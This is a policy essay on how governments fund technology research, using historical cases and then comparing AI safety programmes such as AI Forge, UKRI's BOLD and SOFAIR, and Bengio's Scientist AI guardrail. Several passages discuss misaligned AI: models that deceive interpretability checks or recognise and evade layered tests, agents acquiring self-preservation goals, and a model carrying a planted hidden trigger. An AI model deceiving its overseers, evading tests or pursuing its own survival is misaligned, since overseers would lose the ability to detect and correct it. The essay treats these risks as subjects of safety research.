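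In 2004, most AI researchers thought neural networks had little future. That year Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start a program on them, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet were among the researchers who proposed it with him (CIFAR, 2024). Yann LeCun also took part. The program continues as Learning in Machines & Brains.

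Governments and private donors fund CIFAR. It runs no laboratories and pays mainly for fellowships and meetings, so the program was cheap, although no reliable total exists. The program had no deadline or planned product, and its results were meant only for other researchers.

In 2012, a network built by Hinton and two of his students won the image-recognition contest that started the deep learning boom. Google bought their three-person company within months, and Facebook hired LeCun. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’*, dates their collaboration to the 2004 program.

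CIFAR's *Our Story* rightly calls the institute's fellows "instrumental" in the development of modern AI, but that doesn't show that AI would look different without the institute's money. All three prizewinners had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and they had university posts and other grants. A Swiss group outside the program also trained deep networks on graphics chips, and won image-recognition contests with them in 2011. The program's best-known early idea was to train a network's layers one at a time before training the whole network. This revived interest in the field, but the winning network of 2012 didn't use it. That network relied on graphics chips and on more than a million labelled photographs that an American team had collected.

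CIFAR probably deserves credit for keeping scattered researchers in touch while their subject was unfashionable, which may have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years. Its earlier, smaller decision to offer Hinton a fellowship may have mattered more. Hinton told CIFAR that he came to Canada in 1987 partly because of that offer. Without it, he might not have been in Toronto to teach the students who built the 2012 network.

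### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry put much more money into a different approach to AI. Its Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, was meant to produce a new kind of computer based on logic. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff of the project's central institute, ICOT, at around 100 young engineers. Japan's computer manufacturers owned ICOT, lent it staff and were expected to turn the results into products.

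In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. One rule might be that a drone can land at a site if the site has a pad and the pad is free. If a user asks where the drone can land, the computer returns the sites that meet both conditions. ICOT wanted machines that performed this kind of inference as their basic operation, with many processors checking different sites at once.

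ICOT built single-processor inference machines first and parallel ones later. To make the parallel machines efficient, it gave up some of the convenience of logic programming in its language. Once the computer had picked a rule whose opening conditions held, it could not go back and try another. Older logic languages go back automatically, so a programmer can describe a problem without planning the search.

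By the usual standards for research, the project succeeded. ICOT finished its prototype after three planned stages. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, reviewed the project favourably in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He thought ICOT had shown that logic was an efficient framework for designing machines and software together, and that using many processors brought enormous gains.

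Few people bought the Fifth Generation computers. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) describes the project as a commercial failure that contributed significantly to the theory of parallel logic programming. Ordinary microprocessors were improving so quickly that the project's special inference machines could not keep a useful lead, and ordinary machines also ran the software customers already owned. In a follow-up project, ICOT's researchers adapted their language to run on standard workstations, which removed the main reason to buy the special hardware.

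Unlike XAI, the Fifth Generation project involved the companies that were supposed to adopt the results, and did so from the start. But although the manufacturers lent engineers to the research institute, they did not need what it made. They could take part at little risk, learn what they could and carry on selling the computers their customers wanted.

### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

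HACMS, the secure-software program that Kathleen Fisher started at DARPA, had the much narrower goal of producing vehicles that nobody could hack remotely. Work began in 2012 and ran in three 18-month phases. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports the results but not the cost. All three authors had managed the program, so they were judging their own work, but professional attackers had tested it.

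Researchers developed their methods on open vehicles that everyone in the program could examine. Engineers from the manufacturers then applied the methods to restricted vehicles. For the aircraft team, the open vehicle was a quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

The red team first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles. They had all the documentation and source code but could only attack remotely. They found serious flaws in every vehicle. While the quadcopter was flying, they made it stop responding to its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter.

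The aircraft team then rebuilt the quadcopter's software in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. The team proved that the new version, about 80,000 lines of code, was free of such errors, that the quadcopter would discard any message with the wrong format or credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team attacked it for another six weeks and could not get in. The new version still lacked about a fifth of the original's ability to follow a route by GPS, so there was slightly less to attack, but that can hardly explain the difference.

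The second phase used a harder, more realistic test. Few manufacturers can replace all of a vehicle's software, so the team kept some unverified code and tried to contain it. They used the verified seL4 kernel to split the onboard mission computer into two compartments, one for the verified code that communicated with the ground and one for Linux and an ordinary camera program.

This time the red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it. They attacked from there during a flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way, and after six weeks the red team had failed to disrupt either aircraft. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled, and the test flights happened 18 months ahead of schedule.

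In the last phase, the team added a verified monitor that kept each aircraft inside a permitted area. The monitor still worked on the helicopter after someone playing the role of a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software.

HACMS had the most convincing test of any program described so far, because the attackers knew everything about the design and had beaten the earlier version. Even so, their failure to break in over six weeks doesn't prove that nobody can. The proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the rules excluded attacks that needed physical access. Jamming the radio could still stop messages from arriving.

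### How far industry followed

DARPA had several military programs study how they could use the technology in ground robots, driverless trucks, satellites and other systems. Fisher and her co-authors hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that contractors would then develop the necessary skills and use them on civilian products such as pacemakers.

Formally verifying software has not become normal practice. In 2026, ARIA still had to set up its cybersecurity competition, with a red team modelled on the one in HACMS, to find out how practical these proofs are. The clearest success is seL4, which was in industrial use by 2017 and which Proofcraft still maintains. It was created by a research centre funded by the Australian government, not by HACMS, and the existence of seL4 was one reason DARPA thought HACMS could work.

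Labour was a bigger obstacle than speed. Fisher and colleagues report that the verified kernel seL4 needed 480,000 lines of proof, or about 48 for every line of code. They also cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. On a standard test of sending messages between programs, seL4 was about 10% slower than an unverified competitor, taking 227 processor cycles rather than 206.

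Companies also have little financial reason to spend years on a proof, because they rarely have to pay for the damage their buggy software causes. Fisher and colleagues suggest that proofs could become a very good investment if the law made software companies in some industries liable. Facebook chose a much cheaper tool called Infer, which looks for a few kinds of error and takes less than ten minutes to check a change to the code. Infer guarantees far less than seL4's proofs do, but programmers could use it without changing how they worked.

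### Processors that prevent memory errors

CHERI uses the processor to guard against memory errors, so that even badly written software is safer. Programs store data at numbered addresses and find it using pointers, which on an ordinary processor are just numbers. Suppose a program stores a 16-character name at addresses 1000 to 1015, and an attacker tricks it into reading 100 characters. An ordinary processor will return the name and the next 84 characters, which might include a password. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a common encryption library, leaked secret keys in much this way.

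CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains the address, the limits of the memory it can reach and a list of what the program may do there. The processor checks the limits every time the program uses a capability, so the program above would stop at address 1016. Each capability also has a hidden tag that software cannot write. If an attacker builds a fake capability from ordinary numbers, it has no tag and the processor won't use it.

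DARPA funded CHERI's founding project, at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, from September 2010 to September 2019, according to the project's final report, *CRASH-worthy Trustworthy Systems Research and Development*. Watson, one of the Cambridge leaders, lists seven DARPA and Air Force contracts that supported CHERI under several programs (Watson 2024). When one program ended, the researchers could continue under another.

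Chip companies would not make a more secure processor without software to run on it, programmers would not write for a chip that didn't exist, and few customers knew enough to ask for one. In 2019 the British government tried to solve this problem with a program called Digital Security by Design. Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), a blog by Cambridge security researchers, reported £70 million of public money and a further £117 million from industry, including Arm, Microsoft and Google. Arm designs the processors used in most phones and had worked with the Cambridge team for years. UKRI, the program's public funder, later added £13.5 million.

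UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), by the consultancy RSM, concludes that the program met its initial objectives for activities and outputs. Arm designed and built Morello, a prototype board with a fast CHERI processor, and researchers formally verified the design. Arm was then supposed to include CHERI in a standard design, which a major operating system such as Android or Windows would adopt.

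The evaluators no longer expect this to happen in the medium term. Projects that moved software to CHERI had to change less than 0.1% of the code, but in a collection of programs with 100 million lines, 0.1% is 100,000 lines that somebody has to find, rewrite and test. No large phone or software company demanded the work. CHERI also takes up space on the chip that could go to features customers do ask for.

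Microsoft researchers, working without the British program's money, made a more promising version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside machines such as pumps and appliances. Microcontrollers usually run much less software than phones, so there is less to rewrite. After Microsoft published the work in 2022, the program paid for test boards based on it and gave them to companies to try.

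Three companies planned to sell CHERI microcontrollers in 2025, but none had done so when RSM finished its evaluation that July. The first chips from one of them, SCI Semiconductor, arrived in early 2026, according to CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by one of the company's founders. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026) reports that by September the company had orders worth over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million. The company therefore still relied much more on government money than on sales.

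Another of the three, Codasip, sold its low-end processor business in October for $14.5 million. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) links the modest price to the difficulty of making money from basic processor designs, so the price may have little to do with CHERI. More hopefully, CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) reported that the organisation behind RISC-V, an open processor standard, was adding a form of CHERI to the standard. Any chip company could then use it without depending on a start-up's survival.

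### What the official evaluation can't show

The program beat several of its targets. UKRI counts £238 million of private investment, twice the target, and 405 new jobs against a target of 100. But RSM and UKRI agreed early on that they could not find a suitable comparison group, so the evaluation doesn't show how much of this would have happened anyway. Nearly £132 million of the private investment went to related work outside the funded projects, some of which Microsoft and Google might have done without a British program.

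The program missed its target of having 200 companies evaluate Morello positively, because it never involved that many. About 80% of the companies that answered a survey gave it a positive evaluation.

The evaluation is also inconsistent about whether CHERI stops 70% of known memory-safety flaws or all those reported in the past. Memory errors make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, so CHERI would prevent about 70% of all vulnerabilities if the higher figure is right, but only 49% if the lower one is. Either would be a great improvement for a single hardware change.

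### The reactor that came from submarines

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and also slows down the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The US Navy paid for much of the early development because it wanted submarines that could stay underwater for months, and a light-water reactor is compact enough to fit inside one. Cowan argues that this gave the design a large head start when a market for civilian power appeared, and that light-water reactors were entrenched before competing designs were ready.

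Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, his team adapted a naval design for a site at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, construction began within months and the plant was running less than four years later. Milton Shaw, who led the work and had made his name with light-water reactors, became head of the government's reactor development in 1964, which put him in charge of funding competing designs.

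Governments also tried alternatives to the light-water reactor. The Navy put a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in one of its first nuclear submarines, had trouble with it and replaced it with a light-water one. Britain opened a large gas-cooled station in 1956, the year before Shippingport. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. Britain and France spent 15 years promoting a gas-cooled design with a graphite core, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. The last sale of that design was in 1967. By the end of 1975, Canada's heavy-water reactor was the only potential competitor to light-water reactors left.

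Naval money therefore gave light water an advantage, but other things helped make it permanent. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States already had huge enrichment plants built to make bombs. The British and French designs could run on natural uranium, which was attractive mainly to countries without such plants. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse also sold complete power stations at fixed prices and lost money on them to win a market they expected to be profitable later. Liebowitz and Margolis think the owner of a promising technology should do exactly this.

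Cowan reports that experts considered light water reactors inferior to other designs. That is hard to confirm, because the alternatives never received the same investment or built up the same operating experience. The Navy had no reason to ask which reactor would be cheapest or safest on land. Its money changed the nuclear power industry, although the program was not designed for that purpose.

### What the successes have in common

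| Case | Public money | Years | Who was meant to adopt it | What people adopted | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's neural network program | Small, alongside private donations | Since 2004 | Other researchers | Neural networks, across almost all of AI | Better results once graphics chips and large datasets were available |
| Fifth Generation | ¥54.15bn (about $417m) | 1982–1992 | Japanese computer makers | Some ideas about parallel logic programming | Ordinary computers improved quickly and ran existing software |
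| HACMS | — | 2012–2017 | Military contractors | Verified software in a few specialised systems | It worked, but few customers required proofs |
| CHERI | Over £80m from Britain, plus DARPA's contracts | Since 2010 | Arm, then makers of major operating systems | First microcontrollers in 2026 | The cost of changing existing software |
| Light-water reactors | Part of the naval reactor program | From the late 1940s | The US Navy | Most of the world's power reactors | Naval orders, enrichment plants and cheap early sales |

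Only neural networks and light-water reactors took over their industries. Both could use expensive equipment that others had already paid for. Neural networks ran on graphics chips made for video games, and light-water reactors used fuel from enrichment plants made for bombs. The Fifth Generation project had to build its own computers, and CHERI needs both new chips and changes to old software.

Both also had buyers who wanted the results immediately. The Navy needed submarines, and technology companies could use better image recognition as soon as Hinton's team demonstrated it. HACMS achieved its stated goal more completely than any of the others, but most potential customers could manage without what it offered.

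Japan's Fifth Generation project had a large budget and ten years of support, but these were not enough to change how the technology was built. Patience did help CHERI and neural networks, whose funders supported them long enough for unplanned uses to appear. Planning was less useful than the ARPA model would suggest. Neither of the two big successes came from a program designed to transform the industry it changed, and CHERI's best route to market was not in the original plan.

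Five cases cannot establish any of this. Suppose a researcher considers 20 possible explanations, such as a large budget or a military customer, and none is related to success. If each is present or absent in each case as if by coin toss, each has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%.

The cases are also famous because of how they turned out. Other funders must have backed small groups with unfashionable ideas, as CIFAR did, without getting results, but hardly anyone writes histories of those programs. Without those histories, nobody can tell whether CIFAR had a good method or was lucky in its choice of people.

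## Should governments fund alternatives or make current models safer?

In June 2026, the American and British governments announced new AI research programs with almost opposite approaches. AI Forge, a joint program of DARPA and the NSF, is meant to pay universities to study and secure the kind of model that frontier labs already build. Two British laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, will look for other ways to build AI. China has funded both kinds of research since 2022.

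### How AI Forge works

AI Forge began as one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The White House wanted DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests commercial models. NIST now calls the office the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

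By late August 2026, the administration had produced a finished administrative output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Most of the evidence of progress was paperwork, such as guidance, announcements and requests for information, and AI Forge was at much the same stage.

At the workshop in January 2026, companies and agencies agreed on the problems that became DARPA's list of 15 research challenges. DARPA published the list on 1 June, asked universities what they could contribute, and received nearly 130 replies. Matthew Marge, the program manager, argues that companies have the models and computing while universities have the researchers, so neither can easily do this work alone.

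Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle, on one challenge. A Governing Council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and which of those to fund. The winners have twelve months to produce something they can demonstrate. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) had mentioned projects of $3 million or more, but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, not counting computing. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* adds that teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

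How much of the interpretability work is possible depends on teams' access to models. In the first cycle, teams got access through the cloud, and each estimated how many computing or model credits it needed. Such credits usually buy a model's answers, but tracing a decision through a network requires access to its internal activity. The forum's published rules don't guarantee that access for closed models. Teams could instead study open models through a service such as NDIF, but their findings might not apply to closed ones.

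The companies' level of involvement is also unclear. They helped choose the problems, but the forum's participant list includes only government bodies and universities. DARPA offers companies credibility with national security customers and help from academic researchers, which may be enough to keep them interested. If it isn't, AI Forge, like XAI, will have no frontier lab waiting to use its results.

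The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. An undated tally on the forum's website showed 129 institutions, no active projects and no published results. The organisers promised a schedule for the next cycle on 23 October.

### What DARPA wants from interpretability

The first of DARPA's five original interpretability challenges is to find causes. Many current methods show only correlations. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell that the parcel drone's camera sees a helicopter pad, the network contains that information but may not use it to steer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists the same weakness. DARPA wants methods that identify which mechanism caused a decision and predict how that mechanism will behave under stress.

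The second challenge concerns failures that appear only after many actions, in systems whose internals nobody can see. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 steps to plan a day's deliveries and ends by sending drones to a closed hospital. If investigators have saved its state at every step, they can restart it from step 500 many times. If it keeps failing, the step that caused the failure was probably in the first half, and they can restart from step 250. Ten rounds of halving would narrow 1,000 steps to one. Because the agent behaves a little differently on each run, each round might take 40 runs, or 400 in total. This works only if a single step caused the failure, but DARPA also wants to catch gradual drift, which has no such step.

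The third challenge is to generate explanations automatically, because experts cannot study every model by hand. DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent explanations that don't match what the model did. XAI's captioning networks had the same risk. The fourth challenge is to trace an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools. The fifth is to check AI's scientific results when they go beyond what experts know.

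DARPA revises the list every six months and has already done so once. For the second cycle, GovSignals lists just two interpretability challenges: predicting failures early enough to act and establishing what caused them. The problem of checking scientific results has moved to a new area called AI assurance. XAI was planned around image networks just before the transformer appeared, and frequent revision should help this program avoid the same problem. It also means the agenda will change at least once during every twelve-month project.

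### Britain's search for new designs

UKRI planned to fund one laboratory with £40 million, then decided to fund two with up to £60 million between them, which is about as much as the funding for all of Safeguarded AI. Each lab gets around £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026.

SOFAIR (Science of Fundamental AI Research), under David Barber at University College London, will develop open-source models with new architectures, including some that run on widely available hardware. Barber says today's systems give inaccurate answers and mostly share similar designs. BOLD (British Open-ended Learning and Discovery), under Jakob Foerster at Oxford, will work on new learning algorithms, AI that works alongside people, and robots. Foerster says Britain cannot win by outspending the largest companies, so BOLD will look for methods that are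 more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs".

This might improve safety somewhat. People can rely more on a model that makes fewer mistakes, and a network's design can affect how easy it is to interpret, as network dissection showed by comparing ResNet with GoogLeNet. But UKRI's stated aims are mainly lower cost, wider access and less dependence on foreign companies, and a new architecture could achieve all of these while being as opaque as a transformer.

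Wider access also makes misuse harder to stop, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw one it hosts. If the downloaded model runs on ordinary computers, governments also can't control dangerous AI by watching a few large data centres. The labs are not primarily safety programs, though they may still be good investments for Britain.

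### China's plan

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, issued the first call under its plan for explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods in 2022. The plan covers the basic principles of deep learning, new methods, and uses in science. The foundation wanted to overcome deep learning's black-box problem and strengthen China's position in international competition.

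Much of the first part is mathematics. One old puzzle is why a network with more weights than training examples does well on new data, when it could just memorise them. With a good theory, engineers might be able to predict when a network will fail, which they can't do with a saliency map or a probe. For the second part, the foundation invited work on combining data with written knowledge and on ideas from brain science, much as DARPA had done.

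This mixture is sensible because a theory of existing networks might show which alternatives are worth trying. So far the mixture has had no obvious effect on how companies build AI. China's leading models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, follow the same basic recipe as American ones.

### How much time is there?

The case for working on current models depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI equal to a country of geniuses could exist by 2026 or 2027, and that interpretability had to mature before then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also calls for faster interpretability research now, partly to protect America's lead.

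A simple model shows how much it matters when AI becomes so powerful that later safety work comes too late. The model assumes that the chance of this happening is the same each year, that work on current models pays off after two years, and that a new design pays off after twelve.

| Chance per year that it becomes too late | Still in time after 2 years | Still in time after 12 years | How much more valuable the new design must be |
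|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 81% | 28% | 2.9 times |
| 25% | 56% | 3% | 18 times |

The last column assumes that both kinds of work are equally likely to succeed. If the new design is only a tenth as likely, which is plausible given the history of PPAML and the third wave, each figure in that column is ten times higher.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. If they are right, there is time to develop alternatives. Starting early would be cheaper, since in Arthur's model the cost of helping a rival technology grows with the leader's head start.

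The twelve years could shrink too. HACMS and seL4 needed years of work by scarce experts, but AI can now do much of the proof writing. Faster AI progress therefore reduces both the time available and the time a new design would need. Alternatives that mainly lack skilled labour would benefit most, while any that need enormous training runs would still need funding for them.

### Can current models be made safe enough?

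Amodei aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current approach, including his own, is likely to give high confidence that a superhuman model is not deceiving people. He still thinks interpretability is worth doing as one of several defences.

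Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* raises another doubt, rightly arguing that large models have too many connections for anyone to trace comprehensively. A lab can still catch one dangerous behaviour without tracing every connection, but knowing whether it has caught all such behaviours is a bigger difficulty.

Nanda's layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous model in ten, only one in a thousand will get past all three. But if a model that recognises one test also recognises the other two, the three checks could still miss one in ten. This is a decent argument for funding alternatives, even for someone who expects neural networks to remain in use. A proof about a separate backup controller does not depend on whether the main model is honest, so it fails for different reasons than a test of that model does.

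### Bengio's case for AI that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind CIFAR's neural network program, thinks the industry's main mistake is building agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that training AI to imitate people and earn rewards could give it goals of its own, including self-preservation. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals. In 2025 Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors.

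One use would be as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over every theory that fits the evidence:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose an AI agent proposes rerouting electricity. The most likely theory of how the grid works has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% chance of harm. A less likely theory has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 30% chance. The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action if it used this average, but approve it if it used only the most likely theory.

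Such a system is appealing because doubt makes it more cautious. But a real problem has far more possible theories than a computer could list, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and people would have to trust that network. Bengio and his colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Even if it improves on average, it could still be poor in the unusual cases where a guardrail matters most.

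Hatfield-Dodds's objection to gatekeepers applies here too, since someone could keep asking the Scientist AI for the best next action and carrying it out. The design would protect against an AI that develops its own goals, but not against people with bad goals. Another problem is that companies want agents because agents do useful work. The guardrail is the best answer to this problem because a company could add it to agents it already sells, provided the guardrail's model of the world was at least about as accurate as the agents' models.

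Bengio's proposal has features of both options. It would still train large neural networks with a great deal of computing, but for a different purpose. A lab could therefore adopt it more easily than a system built from logic. The bitter lesson also applies much less to it, because the networks would learn their theories from data instead of relying on rules that people wrote.

### Would a new design make AI more powerful?

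If BOLD finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing, a university could afford to train models that only large companies can build now. But those companies could use the same method with their existing budgets to train models that would now take ten times as much computing. UKRI wants the labs to publish open-source tools, so companies would not have to wait long for the method.

Safety-minded funders face a dilemma because frontier labs will ignore a new design that performs worse than what they have, but one that performs better may bring dangerous capabilities sooner. The safest designs to fund are those that are good enough for a particular job and much easier to verify, such as controllers for power grids or medical devices. CLARA's hybrids could serve this purpose if they work, but they would do little to make general-purpose models safer.

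Work on current models has a similar side effect. DARPA expects AI Forge to speed up adoption by companies and federal agencies, and many of its intended users are military. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a website popular with AI safety researchers, welcomes the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems. Understanding the models better could prevent a terrible mistake by a military AI, but it could also persuade commanders to give AI tasks they would otherwise have kept for people.

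### Who else would pay, and what is left if it fails?

Both sides claim that their work is neglected. DARPA's claim is only partly convincing for interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have teams working on it. It is more convincing for independent tests and open tools, which help a lab's critics and competitors as much as the lab.

New architectures meant to lower costs are less neglected than their supporters suggest. Any company that spends billions on computing has a strong reason to want a cheaper method, because it can keep the savings. It has much less reason to pay for a design that mainly protects the public. On this argument, governments should favour safer designs over cheaper ones, and BOLD and SOFAIR are wrong to put lower cost first.

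If AI Forge falls short of its goals, it should still leave behind open software, test problems and researchers who have worked on recent models. Methods that study only behaviour should outlast those that depend on a model's internals, which may become obsolete when the design changes. The worst outcome is an inspection method that works well enough that labs trust it but misses the dangerous cases, because a lab might then release a model it would otherwise have held back.

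A failed alternative is less likely to give false comfort, because few people would use it. It usually takes more time, and anything useful it produces tends to be specialised, like the probabilistic programming languages that epidemiologists use. Unfashionable ideas occasionally succeed much later, as neural networks did, but nobody can plan on that.

Most of the money should go to making current models safer, because they are already in use and their successors will probably resemble them for at least several years. A smaller share should go to alternatives whose main advantage is safety, including Bengio's guardrail and verified controllers. A government that expects powerful AI within five years should give alternatives an even smaller share, unless they can be added to systems companies already run.

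## What program design could change how AI is built?

Whichever kind of research a government funds, it changes how AI is built only if companies use the results. A company has a financial reason to adopt a safer design when

*A* + *L* + *P* > *R* + *S*

*A* is what the company saves on assurance, the work of testing and certifying a product. *L* is what it saves on liability for accidents, and *P* is any public payment. *R* is the revenue it loses if the design performs worse, and *S* is the cost of switching. Here are invented figures for a company that trains a frontier model and one that makes controllers for grid batteries:

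| Invented figures | Frontier model | Battery controller |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost to weaker performance | $3bn | $20m |
| Cost of switching | $1bn | $10m |
| Saved on assurance and liability | $0.5bn | $25m |
| **Gap for a public payment to fill** | **$3.5bn** | **$5m** |

Safeguarded AI's total budget, about $77 million, is fifteen times the controller company's gap but only 2% of the frontier company's. Better estimates would probably not change this comparison much. If the frontier company lost $1 billion in revenue instead of $3 billion, its gap would still be $1.5 billion.

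Payments to controller makers might also be temporary. If the first companies to switch publish their code and this halves the cost for later companies, *S* falls to $5 million and the gap closes. A program can also target the other terms.

### Choosing the first use

A chatbot company loses little when its product gives a rare wrong answer, but its customers quickly notice if a rival's product is more capable. By contrast, a company that makes grid controllers or medical devices already spends heavily on testing and could be ruined by an accident, and a slightly less capable controller may sell just as well. Starting with such products makes *A* and *L* large and *R* small.

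ARIA's cybersecurity work follows this logic. Dalrymple told ARIA that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, so their operators have a strong reason to want proof that those connections are secure. He also expected to learn faster from software than from physical systems.

The danger is that the design never spreads beyond its first specialised use. Light-water reactors spread from submarines to power stations, but HACMS's verified software has mostly stayed in specialised systems. Nobody has run a controlled study of this choice, so the only evidence is a few such cases.

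### Fitting the tools to existing models

A company that can keep its current model avoids most of *S* and often much of *R*. Suppose the frontier company adds a separate guardrail instead of changing its design. It might spend $50 million connecting the guardrail, lose $200 million because the guardrail blocks some useful actions, and save $150 million on assurance and liability. These figures are also invented, but a large public program could cover a gap of $100 million.

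Any lab could use the toolkit Ammann is building for fleets of AI agents without redesigning a model. Interpretability tools are harder to provide because researchers need to see inside the model. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, told the White House that American companies were blocking this access and falling behind foreign competitors as a result. They proposed NDIF, the shared service that Bau runs, as a template for secure access. Public computing would also help, but researchers would still need permission to study closed models.

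Network dissection was influential and needed only a finished network, which supports developing tools that are easy to add. But because such tools don't require a new design, they are more likely to change how labs test their models than how they build them.

### Prizes and shared benchmarks

A prize pays for a result and lets the entrants choose the method. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and the judges can easily check the answer.

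Some interpretability problems can be described precisely enough for a technical prize. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in a model. They had planted the trigger, so they knew the right answer. DARPA offered $29.5 million over two years for AI that could find and repair software flaws without human help. But Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to the whole alignment problem precisely enough for such a prize.

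One way round this is to base rewards on judgement instead of a test score. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 proposal on LessWrong, gives the example of rewarding a cheap security measure that, according to independent forecasters, reduces the risk of stolen model weights by a set percentage. A reader of Delaney's post suggested judging work in hindsight. Ten juries would review each year's work over the following ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. Both ideas avoid relying on a badly written test, but they reward people who are good at impressing judges.

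Delaney lists other ways prizes can fail. Competitors may keep useful results secret, so several teams repeat the same work. Small teams may also be unable to afford years of unpaid research.

That last problem makes prizes more expensive. The controller company has to spend $10 million on switching before it knows whether the new design will work. If the design works, the company gains $25 million in savings and loses $20 million in revenue, leaving $5 million. With a 50% chance of success, a prize *Z* is just large enough if

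0.5 × ($5m + *Z*) = $10m

so *Z* has to be $15 million, three times the original gap. The funder pays it only half the time, but the average cost is still $7.5 million. If a grant first paid for tests that raised the chance of success to 90%, a prize of about $6.1 million would be enough. Delaney also favours combining grants with prizes.

A benchmark can attract effort without a large prize. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* describes one based on a cryptography library already in use. The task is to prove that functions in the library meet specifications that people have checked by hand. Proving a single function correct can take an expert days. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reproduced 17 of 65 proofs in Lean. The problem is well chosen because the proofs would be useful whatever the scores, but a lab can do well on the benchmark without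 using verified software in its own products.

Prizes are more popular than the evidence for them justifies. *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites successes such as DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. These examples don't show how often prizes fail, or whether grants would have achieved the same results.

Congress has considered a larger scheme. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Booker's office, summarises a bill under which the NSF would offer prizes of at least $1 million. Explainability is one of the possible subjects. According to congress.wiki's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), the House version provides no money and has not advanced since its introduction in February. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

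### Buying safer systems

Governments also buy AI, and can favour suppliers that show their systems are safe. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for American agencies to prefer interpretable systems in high-stakes uses and to count a buyer's lack of understanding of a system as part of its cost.

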